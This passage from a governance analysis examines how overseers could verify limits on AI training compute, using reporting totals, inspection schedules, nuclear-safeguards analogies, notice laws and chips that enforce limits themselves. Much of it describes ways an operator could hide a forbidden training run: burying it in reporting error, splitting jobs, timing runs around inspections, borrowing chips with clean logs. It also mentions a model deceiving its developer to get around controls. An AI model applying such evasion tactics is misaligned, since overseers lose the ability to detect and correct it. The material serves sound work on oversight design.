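The smaller run would be hard to miss in a daily total. In a two-week total, it could easily look like ordinary variation in the company's workload, and in a quarterly total even the larger run might look that way.

Errors in the totals make this worse. Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, the margin of error over two weeks would be 840,000 chip-days, enough for nearly three runs of 10^25 FLOP.

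The random project descriptions would catch some disguised runs. In Dean and Larsen's example, research other than capabilities research takes 4% of computing, or 560,000 chip-days a fortnight for this company. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 289,000 chip-days, so if the company labelled it as safety research, it would make up about half the category. A random sample of 30 projects would almost certainly include it, and an auditor could then investigate. But the company could also report the run openly as capabilities research. It would then be about 3% of that category, for which the scheme requires no project descriptions.

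That design is reasonable for Dean and Larsen's purpose of limiting capabilities research as a whole. Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that delaying only the training runs would let better algorithms accumulate unused, and AI could advance suddenly once the runs went ahead. But an overseer looking for one forbidden run needs more detail than a total.

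The company's job-by-job logs already contain that detail. The overseer could require every batch to list all jobs above, say, 10^24 FLOP. A company with a million H100-equivalents could complete at most 483 jobs of that size in a fortnight, so the list would be short. An operator might split a large run into smaller jobs to keep it off the list. Dean and Larsen's logs would make this harder because they link each research job to the jobs it starts. An auditor could follow those links and add up the compute.

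Lifland considers the auditors' access to such records more important than publishing the totals. Auditors would also have to confirm that the company was not using computing power they couldn't see, such as chips rented elsewhere.

A complete list can still arrive too late. If the nine-day run of 10^25 FLOP on 32,000 chips began just after a fortnightly delivery, and the next batch took a day to process, the overseer would learn of the run six days after it ended. With quarterly batches, that delay would be 82 days.

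## The case for occasional inspection visits

Annual visits may deter violations, even though the overseer could learn of one up to a year late. An operator who cannot alter the logs unnoticed knows from the first day that an inspector will find the run. No data has to leave the building between visits, and inspectors can also discover physical tampering that remote reports would miss.

### Late but certain discovery

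In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) model an operator that gains a fixed amount for each day its violation goes undetected and incurs a fixed penalty once an inspector finds it. The operator gains from cheating only if the daily gain multiplied by the expected number of days before detection exceeds the penalty. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) applies the same test, under which inspections deter a violation if the operator can expect to gain less by cheating than by obeying the rules.

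Suppose each day of secret work is worth $10 million to a company. With one visit a year, the company could start just after the inspector left and gain $3.65 billion before the next visit, so the penalty would have to exceed that to deter it. With a visit every six months, the penalty would only have to exceed $1.83 billion. An overseer can therefore make up for less frequent inspections with heavier penalties.

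Discovery is rarely certain. Shavit's sampling scheme, for example, aims for a 90% chance of catching a run, and at that rate the $3.65 billion penalty would have to rise to about $4.06 billion. Avenhaus and Krieger show that false accusations weaken deterrence, since they harm honest operators.

This reasoning works best for a company under domestic law. It assumes that the gain stops when the inspector finds the violation, as it might if a court ordered the company to delete the model, but an operator with hidden copies of the weights could go on benefiting. It also assumes that somebody can impose the penalty. A government that expected a secret model to give it a lasting military lead might accept any penalty its rivals could impose a year later.

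### What an inspector can find on site

A nuclear inspector can measure a shortfall months after someone removes plutonium from a store. A training run leaves no such shortfall, so inspectors of a data centre depend on its logs.

Inspectors could do other useful work before secure logs exist. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. The remote alternative is to estimate roughly where each chip is from how quickly it answers signals from servers around the world. The chip signs its answers with a secret key, but an operator who extracted the key could have another device answer in the chip's place. This would not fool an inspector who came to look at the chip. Scher and Thiergart think that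 most of the verification methods they review still need years of development, and that physical access can often substitute for them.

Operators would still have ways to hide things from visitors. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) lists ways a nuclear operator might do this. The operator might interfere with the agency's cameras, falsify records, replace real fuel with dummy fuel, or borrow material from another plant until the inspectors have left. A data centre operator could similarly borrow chips with clean logs. The agency counters borrowing by inspecting several plants at the same time or in quick succession. Data centre inspectors could also compare the chips' serial numbers with a list from the previous visit.

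Under its standard agreement, the agency must give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week's notice elsewhere, but it may make some inspections without notice. A day is enough time to stop a training run and load a harmless program, but it should not be enough to rewrite a well-protected log or replace thousands of chips.

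Visits can also protect secrets. IAEA inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls of uranium enrichment plants at short notice, under arrangements that keep details of the technology secret. Inspectors could examine AI chips and their logs on similar terms, without seeing a model's weights or code.

### How the nuclear agency sets its timing

The IAEA's formal objective is the timely detection of any diversion of significant amounts of nuclear material from peaceful use, and deterrence "by the risk of early detection". To decide what is timely, the agency considers how quickly a state could turn the material into part of a bomb.

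The IAEA calls this the conversion time and defines it as the time needed to turn nuclear material, whatever its original form, into "the metallic components of a nuclear explosive device". The estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary facilities, tested its processes and finished all the non-nuclear parts. They exclude the time to transport the material to the conversion plant and to assemble the bomb.

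Detection time is the agency's estimate of "the time available for detection of a step in an acquisition path", for instance from the diversion of material to the end of the path. An acquisition path is the series of steps by which a state could obtain enough metal for one bomb. Planners use detection time to decide how often to inspect. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes an earlier edition of the glossary, which defined detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its detection. That edition also set the goals in the last column below.

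| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Unused compounds and mixtures of these | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals apply to abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a "significant quantity" at once. For plutonium that is 8 kg, roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that the state could build a bomb. A state could also take small amounts over many months, and the agency looks for this by comparing how much material a plant should hold with how much it actually holds, usually over about a year.

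The IAEA accepts longer detection times in some states because one assumption behind its conversion times is less likely to hold there. By default, it assumes that a state may have secret facilities ready to process diverted material. Some states have signed an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and more information. If the agency then finds no sign of diversion or undeclared nuclear work anywhere in the country, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, as it first did for a state in 1999. To cheat, such a state would presumably have to build the secret facilities first, so the IAEA can inspect some of its plants less intensively.

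### Too slow for a warning

Cochran, writing for the Natural Resources Defense Council's side of a long debate, is puzzled that the agency's shortest goal allows a month to notice that plutonium metal is gone, when a state could turn the metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. Cochran considers that estimate realistic because Los Alamos apparently took nine days or less to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb.

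Meeting a ten-day goal would not solve the problem either. Cochran argues that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state from finishing a weapon. In ten days, the agency's staff could not prepare a report for its governing board and have the board refer the matter to the UN Security Council. Inspections are also less frequent than the goals imply, because the agency lacks resources and member states resist them.

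Some diversions would escape even frequent visits. Plants that extract plutonium from used fuel cannot measure it perfectly, and around 0.5% to 1% of what passes through is unaccounted for. Cochran calculates that a state with a large plant could divert a significant quantity in about a month and hide the loss within that error. The same problem arose with fortnightly computing totals, where a 6% error could hide several training runs. In either case, collecting inaccurate figures more often would help little.

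The IAEA's defenders can reply that its timeliness goals were never meant to guarantee detection early enough to intervene. An advisory group proposed the original figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) reports that opinions differed on how timely detection needed to be, and on whether to spend effort on detecting diversions faster or on detecting smaller ones. By then, many member states put more weight on assurance that nobody had diverted anything than on deterrence through early detection. An annual visit can provide that assurance about the past year, but it is much less useful to a government that wants to intervene.

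### Conversion time for a training run

The closest counterpart in AI is the time an operator would need to turn ordinary computing capacity into the finished weights of a forbidden model. Under the agency's cautious assumptions, the operator would already have the data, tested code and connected chips. The period would run from when the operator moved the chips to the forbidden run until training ended. It would exclude testing and release, just as the nuclear estimates exclude assembling the bomb.

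Calculated this way, conversion time depends mainly on how many chips the operator has. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about a month on 100,000 H100 chips. It would take about three days on a million, if the software could use that many efficiently. The nuclear figure has changed far less. The IAEA's 2022 estimate for metal was about the same as the time Los Alamos needed in 1945. A goal for AI inspections would have to change regularly as operators bought more chips.

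The time needed to reach the limit also depends on the starting point, as it does for uranium. Suppose the legal limit is 10^25 FLOP and an operator has lawfully trained a model with 9 × 10^24. The operator could save the model, wait for the inspector to leave and resume training. On 32,000 chips, it would reach the limit in 22 hours. An operator starting from nothing on the same chips would need nine days, and one whose chips were still in boxes might need months.

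It is less clear when conversion time should end. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes detection as early if it comes before a state has gained "any meaningful unauthorized advantage" in AI development. A half-trained model might already provide that advantage, in which case conversion time would be shorter than the training run. If the advantage came only after months of using the model, the overseer would have longer to detect the run. The end point is easier for nuclear planners to set, because a half-finished bomb part is of little use to a state.

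An overseer could match the frequency of its visits to the size of each site. A cluster of fewer than about 790 H100s would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, so an annual visit would come before the run finished. Quarterly visits would be frequent enough for clusters of up to about 3,200. The IAEA similarly makes at most one routine inspection a year at sites with very little nuclear material. But Scher and Thiergart warn that operators may be able to train one model across several sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. The overseer would then have to base its schedule on the combined number of chips.

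### Choosing the date of a visit

Once an overseer has decided how many visits to make, it has to choose the dates. According to *Imperfect Inspection Games*, the mathematics began with the problem of when to check a machine that might fail unnoticed. In 1982 Diamond replaced the machine with an operator who chooses when to cheat. The operator wants the longest possible delay between starting to cheat and being caught, and the inspector wants the shortest.

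Suppose an inspector always comes at the end of the year and can make one extra visit. Each visit reveals any violation that has already begun, even one that has stopped, which for AI requires reliable logs. If the extra visit is always at midyear, an operator that starts a violation on 1 January or just after the midyear visit has half a year before discovery.

A secret date can do better. Let the year have length 1, let the operator start at time *t*, and let the extra visit take place at time *x*, no later than some cut-off *c*. The inspector draws *x* at random with probability density *g*(*x*), and *G*(*t*) is the chance that the visit has happened by time *t*. If it has, the violation continues until the end of the year, a delay of 1 − *t*. Otherwise the delay is *x* − *t*. The average delay is therefore:

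*D*(*t*) = (1 − *t*) *G*(*t*) + ∫ₜᶜ (*x* − *t*) *g*(*x*) d*x*

The operator would choose whichever start gave the longest average delay, so the inspector should make all starts up to *c* equally good. This means that *D* must not change with *t*:

*D*′(*t*) = (1 − *t*) *g*(*t*) − *G*(*t*) − [1 − *G*(*t*)] = (1 − *t*) *g*(*t*) − 1 = 0

So *g*(*t*) = 1/(1 − *t*). The probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes the cut-off:

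∫₀ᶜ d*x*/(1 − *x*) = −ln(1 − *c*) = 1, so *c* = 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632

An operator that starts at *c* faces no further visit until the end of the year, so the delay is 1 − *c* = 1/e of a year. Starting earlier gives the same average delay, and starting later gives a shorter one. The longest average delay is therefore 134 days, compared with 183 for the midyear visit. For the example company gaining $10 million a day, the penalty needed to deter it would fall to $1.34 billion.

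No other way of choosing the date can improve on this, because the operator can randomise too. Avenhaus and Krieger show that by starting on the first day with probability 1/e and otherwise at a random later time, the operator can ensure an average of 134 days before detection, whatever the inspector does. The inspector can choose the date simply by drawing a random number *U* between 0 and 1 and visiting when a fraction 1 − e^(−*U*) of the year has passed. A draw of 0.5 gives day 144.

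Avenhaus and Krieger also give results for more visits:

| Extra visits a year | Longest delay, evenly spaced visits | Longest average delay, secret visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183 days | 134 days |
| 2 | 122 days | 78 days |
| 3 | 91 days | 55 days |
| 11 | 30 days | 16 days |

Secrecy nearly halves the delay when visits are frequent, but imperfect inspections undo some of the benefit. If a single secret visit has a 10% chance of missing a violation, the average delay rises from 134 days to 148.

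The larger difficulty is that the operator must not know the visit has taken place, or must be unable to change its plans when it finds out. Remote instruments could check a site unnoticed, but the operator would notice an inspector walking into its data centre. It could wait for the extra visit and start a training run the next day. Under the random schedule, the visit comes on day 134 on average, which would leave 231 days until the end of the year and make the overseer worse off than with the fixed midyear date.

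*Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) studies a sequential version of the game, in which the players make new decisions as the year goes on. If the operator can see each visit and react to it, evenly spaced visits are the inspector's best option. For physical inspections of a data centre, 183 days is therefore a more realistic figure than 134.

Surprise visits can still help keep operators honest. At plants that make nuclear fuel, the IAEA combines random visits at short notice with "mailbox declarations", in which the operator files its production data almost as soon as it has them. The operator has to commit to its figures before it knows whether an inspector is coming to check them. A data centre could do the same without an outgoing link by depositing a daily list of its jobs in a sealed device on site.

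### Longer than the run itself

Even the 134-day average is longer than many training runs. By day 134, the operator in the earlier example of a 100-day run would have had its model for 34 days, and an operator whose run took nine days would have had its model for 125. These are averages for the operator's best start dates, so in some years the wait would be much longer.

Diamond's schedule is also poor at catching a run in progress, because it is designed to shorten the average delay. A nine-day run that began on 1 January would have a 2.5% chance of coinciding with the secret visit, and a 100-day run would have a 32% chance. Since the secret visit never falls after day 231, an operator could start a 100-day run then and finish it 34 days before the next inspection, with no risk of interruption.

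An overseer that wants to stop runs has a deadline for detecting them, which *Timely inspection and deterrence* calls the "critical time". If that deadline is the end of the run, the gap between visible visits must be shorter than the run. Four evenly spaced visits a year would catch every 100-day run before it ended, though perhaps only on day 91. For nine-day runs, the overseer would need about 41 visits a year to each site.

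At that rate, the overseer might as well keep inspectors there permanently. The IAEA's standard agreement already allows continuous inspection at plants that handle large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Seven of the eight proposals for verifying AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include on-site inspectors. The arrangement they consider technically sufficient is close to the constant on-site observation that the MIRI draft requires.

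## The case for notices tied to events and for automatic limits

Reports on a fixed schedule arrive at the same rate whether or not the operator is doing a large training run. The alternative is to tie reports to events, so that operators declare each large run before it starts, or when a smaller run grows past a threshold. The overseer would then know about an honest operator's run from the first day, and would need usage records only to confirm the declaration.

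Suppose an operator declares a run of 10^26 FLOP on 32,000 H100 chips, starting on 1 March. At 40% of peak speed, the run should take about 90 days, so the usage records for March should total about a million chip-days. If they total two million, the overseer can ask the operator what the extra million were used for. If operators must declare every job of that size, an undeclared job on 32,000 chips breaks the rule even if the overseer can't prove that it is training.

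Companies can usually give this notice because they reserve chips and plan training well in advance. The EU AI Act relies on the same reasoning.

### Deadlines in current law

Three laws set the main deadlines. The EU's is in Article 52 of the AI Act (official text in European Commission, *Article 52*). California's are in SB 53, in force since January 2026 (reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's are in the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Legislature), which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

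| Duty | What starts the clock | Deadline | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: notice of a model above 10^25 FLOP | The model reaches the threshold, or the company learns that it will | Two weeks | Before or during training |
| California: incident report | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Usually after training |
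| New York: incident report | The developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Usually after training |
| Both states: summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The calendar | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Usually after training |

Only the EU deadline can start before training. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells companies to estimate a model's total training compute before the main pretraining run. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the company has two weeks to notify the Commission. If not, the company must keep tracking its usage in case the total reaches it later. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. It does not have to include the chips' location or the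 dates of the run, which an overseer would need to compare the notice with usage records.

Two weeks is long enough to finish a small run. If a company makes its estimate on the day training starts, 32,000 H100s can complete about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP before the final deadline. The nine-day run of 10^25 FLOP would end five days before that deadline. The law requires companies to notify "without delay", but it does not require them to wait for an answer before training. A notice meant to help stop a run would have to arrive a set time before the start date.

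The EU deadline remains in place after the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates to 27 July 2026. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has also been able to enforce the duty with fines since 2 August.

Neither state law requires a developer to announce a training run. Both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including the compute used for reinforcement learning, and this threshold excludes most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. New York will also require large developers to register, but the form covers their owners, addresses and contacts, not their training plans.

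Incident deadlines can't reveal an undeclared run either. Both states define a critical safety incident mainly by harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Such deception could happen during training, but a company that secretly trains a model without an incident has nothing to report. If an incident does occur, the company would have to admit that the model exists in order to report it.

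The quarterly summaries could reveal a model before its release, though probably only once the developer was using it internally. California lets developers set another reasonable schedule, while New York's regulator must agree to any change. New York's fines are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The company in the earlier inspection example, which gained $10 million from each day of secret work, would earn back the maximum first fine in under three hours.

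These state laws may not last in their present form. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary notice before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving other partners access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The order disclaims any power to require licences or advance approval, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The White House finalized a testing framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system and noted that the public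 still did not know which models it covered. Notice at this stage could help stop a release but would usually come too late to stop training.

### Undeclared runs and old thresholds

A dishonest operator will not declare its training run, so the overseer will learn of the run only through other monitoring, with whatever delay that involves. If usage data arrives in quarterly batches, requiring declarations does not make the data on an undeclared run arrive any sooner. Declarations let an overseer spend less time on honest operators, but they cannot replace a reporting schedule designed to catch dishonest ones.

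A company could also declare a run as smaller than it is, or train a model that the rules do not cover. The EU duty applies to models placed on the EU market, so it may not cover models kept for internal research. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Those auditors could catch some of these cases by comparing declarations with job logs, if their contracts gave them access to both.

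Thresholds also go out of date. Ansari cites an estimate that the computing used for frontier training has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest runs would be a sixteenth the size of the largest runs two years from now. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably exceed the EU threshold within months. The Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, although a review was among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

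It is unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. One proposal that Ansari cites would raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically, whereas Anthropic now recommends that rules begin at 10^25. More ordinary models cross a fixed threshold as computing budgets grow, but better algorithms also let developers build dangerous models below it. If the threshold is used only for detection, setting it too low is safer than setting it too high, because a regulator can easily read a few dozen notices a year. In the EU, setting it too low burdens developers more, because they must also test any model above the threshold and reduce its risks.

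California's Department of Technology will review the state's definitions every year from January 2027, but it can only recommend changes. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check this.

Another option is to base the duty on the developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends this for federal reviews, because a system's abilities now come from a combination of models, computing power and the software around them. Listed companies could be required to declare all their large jobs, whichever model the jobs contributed to. This would avoid arguments about what counts as a separate model, but it would miss any new company or secret government project that was not on the list.

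### Chips that enforce a limit themselves

An overseer would have less need for timely reports if the chips could not carry out a forbidden run. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips with a "guarantee processor", which is the enclosed monitoring processor described earlier with the added ability to check the chip's work against a set of rules. It might, for example, block training above a certain number of FLOP unless the model had passed specified safety tests. The same hardware could instead produce signed evidence of what the chip had done, without restricting its work.

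Ansari describes a simpler design by Petrie, in which small security circuits deduct each authorised computation from a usage allowance. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. If every chip had an allowance of 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, about a week's work at 40% of peak speed, a cluster of 32,000 chips could perform 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP before it needed a new allowance. A run of 10^25 FLOP on that cluster would stop without an alert or a court order unless the overseer renewed the allowance.

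The same allowance would not stop an operator with 100,000 chips, which could perform 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP between them. Chips used to answer customers' questions would also use up their allowance each week, although they were not training anything. An effective limit would therefore have to depend on how many chips were working together and what they were doing. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips might allow any computation in a small cluster with slow connections to the outside, and apply stricter rules to larger clusters.

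More ambitious rules are harder to write. A chip would need a program that could tell whether any computation was dangerous, but the danger often depends on what people do with the result. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect a mixture of outright bans on some kinds of training and a duty to share verified test results for other powerful models. According to Ansari, no working prototype of this kind of metering circuit exists yet. Older chips without these circuits would need separate controls for years.

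Inspectors would still have to look for tampering. Aarne and Petrie propose examining in detail a random sample of one in 1,000 finished chips. If a manufacturer had secretly altered 1,000 chips, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With 32,000 altered chips, enough for the nine-day run, it would almost certainly include one. But a single altered chip might be enough to steal a finished model, and the sample would have only a 0.1% chance of including it. Sampling at the factory would also miss any tampering after delivery.

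### Detecting a violation or blocking it

Aarne and Petrie compare two treaties that use this hardware. Under the first, chips only provide evidence, and states respond to a violation by other means, such as abandoning the limits in turn. Under the second, the chips enforce the rules, and no state can change the rules on its own chips without the others' signatures. A state that wanted to leave the second treaty would have to make new chips without the restrictions, which would take time and give its rivals warning.

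Aarne and Petrie think a treaty based on detection would probably be more stable than one based on blocking. If one state cheats under a detection treaty, its rival can respond as soon as it finds out. Under a blocking treaty, a state might secretly find a way around the restrictions while its rival's chips still obeyed them. The rival would then need time to unlock its own chips. Meanwhile, the cheating state could extend its lead and refuse to sign any update that fixed the flaw.

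A simplified version of their model shows why this delay matters. Let the value of keeping the treaty be 1, and let *V* be the value of winning an AI race. Let *w* be the chance that the first state to cheat wins if the race avoids catastrophe, and *d* the chance of catastrophe. If losing and catastrophe are both worth zero, cheating has an expected value of (1 − *d*)*wV*. A state therefore does better by complying when:

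*d* > 1 − 1/(*wV*)

With *V* = 1.5 and *w* = 0.75, an 11% chance of catastrophe is enough to make compliance the better choice. Aarne and Petrie's model gives about 10% for similar values. If a longer head start raises *w* to 0.9, the required chance rises to 26%. If a quick response lowers *w* to 0.6, compliance is better even with no risk of catastrophe. The values are guesses, but comparing them shows how slow detection or a slow response can undermine a treaty.

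Aarne and Petrie favor detecting violations over blocking them, except when a violation could bring a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. They thought such a violation implausible in 2025 because, with nearly real-time verification, the violator would have only hours to act. Quarterly reports would allow up to 91 days, so the case for detection over blocking depends on fast reporting.

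### Updating the rules and switching chips off

Rules built into chips have to change as AI develops. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, a group of major states must all sign each update, which expires after a set time, such as three months. A chip locks itself if it has not received a new update by then. An operator could wait until the last day to install a stricter rule, so with a three-month expiry, the old rule could stay in force for about as long as the worst delay with quarterly reports. Early versions might expire after a month so that states could correct mistakes sooner.

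Expiry dates also give each state the power to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. To prevent this, a majority could be allowed to extend the current rules. But with only three states in the group, any two could refuse an extension to force concessions from the third. If a single signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. Chips could report which version of the rules they were running, but the state might claim that some chips had gone missing.

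Operating licences, which work much like the offline licensing described earlier, would let a government disable missing chips by refusing to renew their licences. The government could also use this power to shut down a political opponent's data centre. Chips could instead accept a licence from any one of several major states, so they would stop only if all of those states refused. This would protect users better, but a single friendly state could then keep a cheat's chips running.

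Aarne and Petrie also suggest a minimum level of use that no government could remove. Small clusters and models that the authorities had once approved could always run. An expired licence would then stop a new training run without cutting off a hospital that relied on an approved model. They expect this to be very difficult to build into early versions, so the first chips of this kind might have to lock completely.

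## How long frontier training runs last

The largest training runs whose length is publicly known took about 100 days. With monthly reports, an overseer could stop a run of that length before it finished. But developers choose how long to train, and one with enough chips could cross a legal threshold within days.

### Measured durations

Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about as long. The research group Epoch AI used these two runs to set the starting training length in its forecast, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), at 100 days.

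A larger sample shows runs getting longer. Emberson and Edelman (2025) analysed 38 large language models for Epoch AI in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*. Each model came out after 2020 and was among the five largest by training compute at the time. Training time multiplied by about 1.4 each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. If that trend had continued from Grok-3, the largest runs for models released at the end of 2026 would have lasted about six months.

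Frontier training runs may well have been shorter than steady growth would imply. GPT-4 and Grok-3 came out two years apart and took about the same time to train. In the low case of its forecast, Epoch AI keeps the largest runs at 100 days because competition pushes developers to release better models often. In its middle case, they lengthen by about 13% a year, which would bring them to roughly four months at the end of 2026.

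Developers now publish fewer details about training, so there is little direct evidence for 2026. Anthropic has given a start date for its next model, but the finish date is not public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), listed a delay to the model's pretraining of at least six weeks, from November to January, among the steps the company had taken to slow down (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

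Reinforcement learning adds to these figures, but its length is even less well documented. The $2.6 million spent on it for MiMo-V2.6-Pro would rent 5,000 chips for 11 days at $2 per chip-hour. Reinforcement learning probably takes longer at the largest companies. Transformer reported in 2025 that training after pretraining was starting to cost about as much as pretraining.

### The economic limit

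A developer that trains for too long will lose to a rival that starts later with better chips and methods. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) used this idea to estimate how long a run can usefully last.

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and must finish by time *T*. It buys its chips and starts training at time *S*. The computing speed that a dollar buys grows exponentially at a rate *g* per year, so the total computing per dollar by the deadline is:

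*F*(*S*) = *H*₀ e^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*)

Here *H*₀ is the speed that a dollar bought at time zero. Waiting makes the first factor larger and the second smaller. The best starting time is where the derivative is zero:

*F*′(*S*) = *H*₀ e^(*gS*) × [*g*(*T* − *S*) − 1] = 0, so *T* − *S* = 1/*g*

The best length is therefore 1/*g* years. If a run were longer, the developer would gain more from better chips by starting a day later than it would lose in training time.

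Better algorithms have the same effect, because a method that needs a third of the FLOP is worth as much as three times the chips. If algorithms improve by a factor *A* each year and the computing per dollar by a factor *B*, the two growth rates add up:

*L* = 1/(ln *A* + ln *B*) years

Epoch AI puts *A* at 3, with an interval of 2 to 6, and *B* at 1.35. The limit is then 1/(1.099 + 0.300) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty in both rates gives an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the past trend continues, the largest runs would reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

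Algorithms may be improving faster than that. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates a sixfold gain each year. With *A* = 6, the limit falls to 1/(1.792 + 0.300) = 0.478 years, or 5.7 months.

Epoch AI's figure of 8.6 months leaves out budget growth, on the grounds that a developer can add new chips during a run instead of waiting for more money. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer does this but keeps the algorithm it started with. Much of the computing then comes from chips that arrive late in the run, so a developer that starts later loses less computing and still gains a better algorithm. This makes the best run shorter. Their 2022 growth rates give 10.2 months for this case. The last column below shows the results of the same equation with the newer rates and with budgets growing 2.8-fold a year, as in their original estimate.

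| Yearly gain from algorithms | Limit with a fixed budget | Limit with a growing budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12.1 months | 8.8 months |
| 3-fold | 8.6 months | 6.6 months |
| 6-fold | 5.7 months | 4.7 months |
| 10-fold | 4.6 months | 3.9 months |

The lower rows became more plausible in 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger runs also reduce the loss, so this doesn't mean that algorithms are improving seven times faster. Progress on measures of what the models can do has not sped up as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

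Even very fast progress would shorten the limit only modestly, because the formula uses the logarithm of the gain. With a fixed budget, algorithms would have to improve about 43-fold a year to bring the limit below 90 days. The economic argument therefore gives little reason to expect that the largest runs will soon be too short for monthly reports to catch.

### How well the limit fits past runs

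Past runs are better evidence for the limit than for the reasoning behind it. Among 95 training runs from the 2010s and early 2020s, the longest took 4,320 hours, or six months, in 2019. That is longer than the 5.4 months given by the tightest version of the formula, with the growth rates assumed at the time, but the other versions allowed nine months or more. The run also slightly exceeds the recalculated limit of 5.7 months, so that figure is better treated as a rough guide than a strict maximum.

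On average, developers used a type of chip that had been on the market for 2.54 years, which roughly halved the computing speed they got per dollar. If they had been balancing the length of a run against the quality of the chips, they would have bought more recent ones. The formula also implies that, among runs in the same year, longer ones should use less efficient chips, but in the data this pattern appears only in 2016, which has just four runs. Longer runs also gave much more computing per dollar spent on chips, so many developers could have got better value by training for longer.

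Two of the formula's assumptions help explain the poor fit. The formula assumes hardware improves a little every day, but new chips arrive every year or two, so delaying a run by a month usually gains nothing. It also counts the full price of the chips as a cost of one run, although the developer can keep using them afterwards. Researchers associated with EleutherAI, a group that develops open AI models, said they did not plan their runs around future hardware in this way.

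Developers more likely weigh the benefit of further training against the disadvantage of releasing a model late. In the passage on Anthropic's delay, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company under this pressure will often stop well before the economic limit. Sevilla and colleagues also expect real runs to be shorter than their estimates, because developers avoid tying up money when progress is hard to predict and because long runs break down. They cite the logbook of OPT, a Meta language model whose developers could not train for more than one or two days at a time because of hardware failures.

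An overseer can use the limit to judge the longest a run might last. But the formula doesn't give a minimum length, which matters more for choosing a reporting interval.

### More chips, fewer days

The table shows how far extra chips can shorten a run at 40% of peak speed, if the software can use them all efficiently.

| H100-equivalents | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
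| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

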